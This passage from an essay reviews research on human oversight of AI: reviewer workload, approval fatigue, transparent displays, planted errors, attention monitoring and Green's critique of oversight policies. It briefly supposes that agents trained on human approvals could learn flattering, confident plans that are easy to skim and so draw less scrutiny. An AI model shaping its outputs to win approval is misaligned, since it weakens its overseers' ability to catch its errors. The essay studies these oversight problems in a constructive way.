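| The 120 riskiest, 3 minutes each | 6 hours | 9 | 7.2 |
| The 60 riskiest, 6 minutes each | 6 hours | 8 | 7.7 |

Rushing through all 200 requests lets about two more harmful ones past each day. Checking a random 120 is even worse, because four harmful requests get through unchecked. Cutting the number of requests helps only if the software is good at choosing which ones to show. With 120 requests at three minutes each, the selection has to include at least eight of the ten harmful ones to beat rushing through all 200.

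The formula probably overstates how much a rushed reviewer catches, because it assumes that even a very short check catches something. If understanding a request takes two minutes, a 1.8-minute check might catch almost nothing. The formula also assumes that the reviewer is as careful in the sixth hour as in the first.

Real reviewers can have much less time than this. Faas and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. At three minutes each, the task would have taken just over four hours. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The policy researcher Ben Green also says human overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

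It is hard to tell from existing experiments how much spending longer on a check helps. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent longer on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect, but part of the extra time must have gone into repairing it. A better test would set the reviewing time in advance and count the defects people find.

### Designing the job around the overseer

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that good design and organization can make oversight effective, which they define as making harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for an overseer: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone.

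On their account, monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the overseer can notice it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires a person who can act and an action that will work in the circumstances. Failures at different points need different fixes. If a warning is missing from the screen, training the overseer to be more alert won't help.

Gaube and colleagues also recommend dividing oversight among several people. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient, while a developer looks for declining accuracy across many patients and retrains the system. A compliance officer might have the authority to order the retraining. This seems sensible because some problems, such as unfair treatment of a group, may be invisible in any single case, and because the radiologist doesn't have to catch everything.

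Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template showed that it could become unclear which of two overseers was responsible. This suggests that the template can expose a badly designed role on paper, but not that it reduces harm in practice. The researchers acknowledge that explanations and transparency don't guarantee understanding, that people are poor at monitoring passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can reward people for accepting a system's output quickly.

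A well-designed job also has to keep people willing to do it. Faas and colleagues use the SMART theory, which holds that good work is stimulating, lets people develop mastery, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. Their workshop participants, who came from psychology and computer science, wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI graded, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers.

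These wishes are reasonable, but meeting them may not improve the checking. Participants liked looking for mistakes that the AI was prone to make, which should help. They also liked concentrating on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which may well be the ones that least need a human check. The workshops are good evidence of what frustrates overseers and what they want from an interface, but they did not test whether the resulting designs help people catch more errors.

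### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more pessimistic. They argue that prolonged use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires, and that current agents make this worse. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The agent does the work, so its user gets less practice and loses skills or never develops them.
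2. The user still has to approve the agent's actions, often many times in a session. This leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.
3. Developers may treat approvals as evidence of success and train agents to get more of them. Confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim would then do well.
4. Such plans invite even less scrutiny, so the quality of approvals falls further.

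They summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer".

The most plausible part of the argument is that skills fade without practice, an idea that goes back to Bainbridge. For AI specifically, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. Lower connectivity could mean that the writers were making less effort at the time, not that they had lost an ability.

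Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment gives the argument some indirect support. The share of hidden defects that people fixed rose from 17 percent among Python beginners to 39 percent among intermediate programmers and 57 percent among advanced ones. If using agents erodes programming skill, it should therefore make people worse at supervising agents. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents was also not associated with how many defects people fixed, and people who often delegated complex tasks did no worse than those who rarely did. This doesn't rule out a gradual loss of skill, because frequent users may have been more capable to begin with. Following the same people for a year or more would be a better test.

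The feedback loop in the last two steps is possible but not established. The concern is reasonable because developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. Showing that the loop exists would require evidence that approvals from tired reviewers had made an agent's plans harder to scrutinize.

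One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, often as part of a plan with many steps. This is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people can't get better at it.

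The criticism of current design is more convincing than the claim of lasting harm. A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's work, judge whether each step is safe and answer the agent's requests, usually with an interface that wasn't built for all of these tasks. This would be a problem even if nobody's abilities declined.

### Transparent displays

Mitchell and colleagues recommend many remedies in their position paper but do not test them. Transparent displays, which show what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next, have been tested in many experiments. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments published up to January 2021, more than half of them in military settings.

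Although a transparent display gives the supervisor more to read, it raised workload in only two of the experiments that reported workload. In one, people's eyes rested on the display for longer. In the other, NASA-TLX ratings rose, mainly on the physical demand scale, which the researchers attributed to the extra text. The rest found no change or a decrease.

The benefits of transparency were also mixed. It improved situation awareness in some of the nine experiments that measured it and had no effect in others. Transparency seemed most useful when people had to judge a system's proposals. In several experiments, it made them better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, but in one experiment people also took longer to respond.

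In studies with licensed nuclear operators, the design of the automation's displays affected how well operators performed. When displays and messages explained what the automation was doing with individual components, operators found the work less complex and responded faster to faults. A later experiment added separate displays about automation that ran the whole plant. Workload did not change, but operators detected fewer deviations in the process, perhaps because the new displays drew their attention away from the plant.

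The review is less informative about supervising a car. In six of the 17 experiments, including two on automated driving, people only watched and never had to intervene, so the results can't show whether transparency helps someone take over. Twelve of the 17 tested students or other non-experts. The review also predates today's AI agents, which can produce far more text than anyone could read. A transparent display for an agent probably has to show the few facts that bear on a decision, not the whole record of the agent's reasoning.

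### Fewer and better-timed approval requests

The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Mitchell and colleagues suggest setting limits within which an agent can act freely, letting software check whatever doesn't need human judgment, and grouping related actions so the person can review a finished piece of work. For example, an agent might edit files in a test folder without asking but need permission to delete customer records.

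Grouping related changes leaves the supervisor with fewer decisions, but each one is larger and matters more. The supervisor can more easily see how the changes fit together, but could easily overlook a dangerous one if 20 arrive at once. Someone also has to decide in advance which actions are safe.

Vigilance research supports better timing but also suggests a limit. In Warm and colleagues' air traffic experiment, cues kept performance steady only when they were perfectly reliable. If the same is true when people supervise agents, they can safely relax between requests only when the software almost never fails to ask about something important. Fewer requests also leave more time for each, but people may not use that time, since even careful code reviewers in Wu and colleagues' survey often approved actions without a close look.

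Designers can also add a small extra step to the decisions that matter most. For example, the supervisor might record a view before seeing the AI's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't shape it. The supervisor then has to do part of the task independently, which takes time and may be unpopular. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that people tend to dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so designers who rely on satisfaction ratings may remove a useful safeguard.

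### Breaks, rotation and practice by hand

Breaks and rotation require the supervisor to stop before feeling unable to continue. They also require a second person who can take over and enough time to brief them, because a new supervisor starts with little idea of what the system has been doing.

The best direct evidence comes from Helton and Russell's laboratory tasks, in which rest helped but switching to another watching task did not. This suggests that moving a reviewer from one queue of requests to a similar one may achieve little. But the sessions were too short to show how often someone who reviews AI output all day should rest. A bored driver may also need an occasional small task instead of rest.

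Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between versions of the same task with and without AI, which would give them both variety and practice. Regular practice by hand takes time and reduces output somewhat, because the machine could have done the work faster. The case for it assumes that skill helps people catch errors, which is plausible, but Dissanayake and colleagues' data show only a correlation. An employer could test this by randomly assigning some reviewers to work without AI one day in ten, then comparing how many errors each group caught after six months.

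Practice maintains the knowledge a supervisor needs to recognize and fix mistakes. It can't keep a skilled person attentive, so it helps a programmer who has forgotten how the code works more than it helps a daydreaming driver.

### Planted errors and attention monitoring

An employer can check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many they catch. Reviewers then have to treat every case as a possible test, and someone has to make the errors realistic and ensure they never cause harm.

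Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch defects, which reviewers can't report accurately. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were usually confident even when they had missed a defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they did not.

Planted errors can measure how well people check, but it is less clear whether they also improve checking. In the same experiment, people fixed 28 percent of hidden defects in the first half and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. The feedback may have made them more careful, but they had also become more familiar with the tasks and the interface. Every participant got the feedback, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Planted errors might also help because, in vigilance research,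 people catch more signals when signals are more common.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is a poor trigger, however. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80 percent of errors and meets five planted ones a week:

chance of missing at least one = 1 − 0.8^5 = 67 percent

A careful reviewer would set off the alarm in two weeks out of three. Planting 50 errors would make it fairly easy to distinguish a reviewer who catches about 40 from one who catches about 25. But at three minutes each, they would add two and a half hours of checking, so it makes more sense to spread them over several weeks.

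Employers can also monitor how people review. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for signs such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who fixed a hidden defect spent 62 percent of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43 percent for those who did not fix it. Eye movements were not a reliable sign. These measures may stop working once people know about them, since a reviewer can leave a request open without reading it. Monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and employers could reuse the data to judge performance.

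Driver-monitoring cameras apply the same idea to cars by requiring drivers to keep looking at the road and respond to warnings. This addresses drivers' tendency to look away more with automation on, but it does little about daydreaming. In Strayer and colleagues' study of commuters, the car issued more warnings as drivers gained experience, which is some evidence that warnings alone don't solve the problem. The study had no comparison group that received no warnings, so it can't show how much worse the drivers' attention would have been without them. The most useful test of a camera would be whether drivers notice more hazards with it, not just whether they look at the road for longer.

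### Duties that people cannot perform

Some oversight duties may be beyond human ability however well an organization designs the job. Green makes the best case for this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people can't do the oversight these policies require, so the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. In his view, they create a "false sense of security" and make it easier for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility.

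Human oversight could leave the public worse off if officials overestimate how many errors a reviewer will catch and approve a worse system as a result. Suppose that staff who decide benefit claims by hand make 40 serious errors per 1,000 cases, and that an algorithm makes 80. Officials approve the algorithm because they assume that a human reviewer will catch three-quarters of its errors, leaving 20. If the reviewer catches only 40 percent, which is about the rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, the review prevents 32 errors but 48 remain, eight more than when staff decided by hand.

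Green therefore wants to regulate government algorithms mainly through institutional oversight instead of human oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

If an agency is going to use the algorithm anyway, an imperfect reviewer is better than none, since 48 errors are better than 80. But Green argues that the promise of a reviewer can be what persuades an agency to use the algorithm. How much a reviewer can help also depends on the task. One person can't check 200 requests a day at three minutes each, and reacting within a second after hours of uneventful driving may be nearly impossible. Reviewing five important decisions a day, with good evidence and an hour for each, is much more manageable.

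Gaube and colleagues accept part of this argument, saying that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made up of many interacting agents. They differ from Green mainly on what to do when nobody knows whether oversight works. They offer ways to improve it, while Green would not let a government agency go ahead until it had evidence.

Green's rule seems right where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse. In the benefits example, the agency could plant errors in a trial to find out how many its reviewers catch under a normal caseload. If they catch 40 percent, the agency should plan for 48 remaining errors, not 20. It could then improve the algorithm, use it only for simpler claims, or keep deciding claims by hand.
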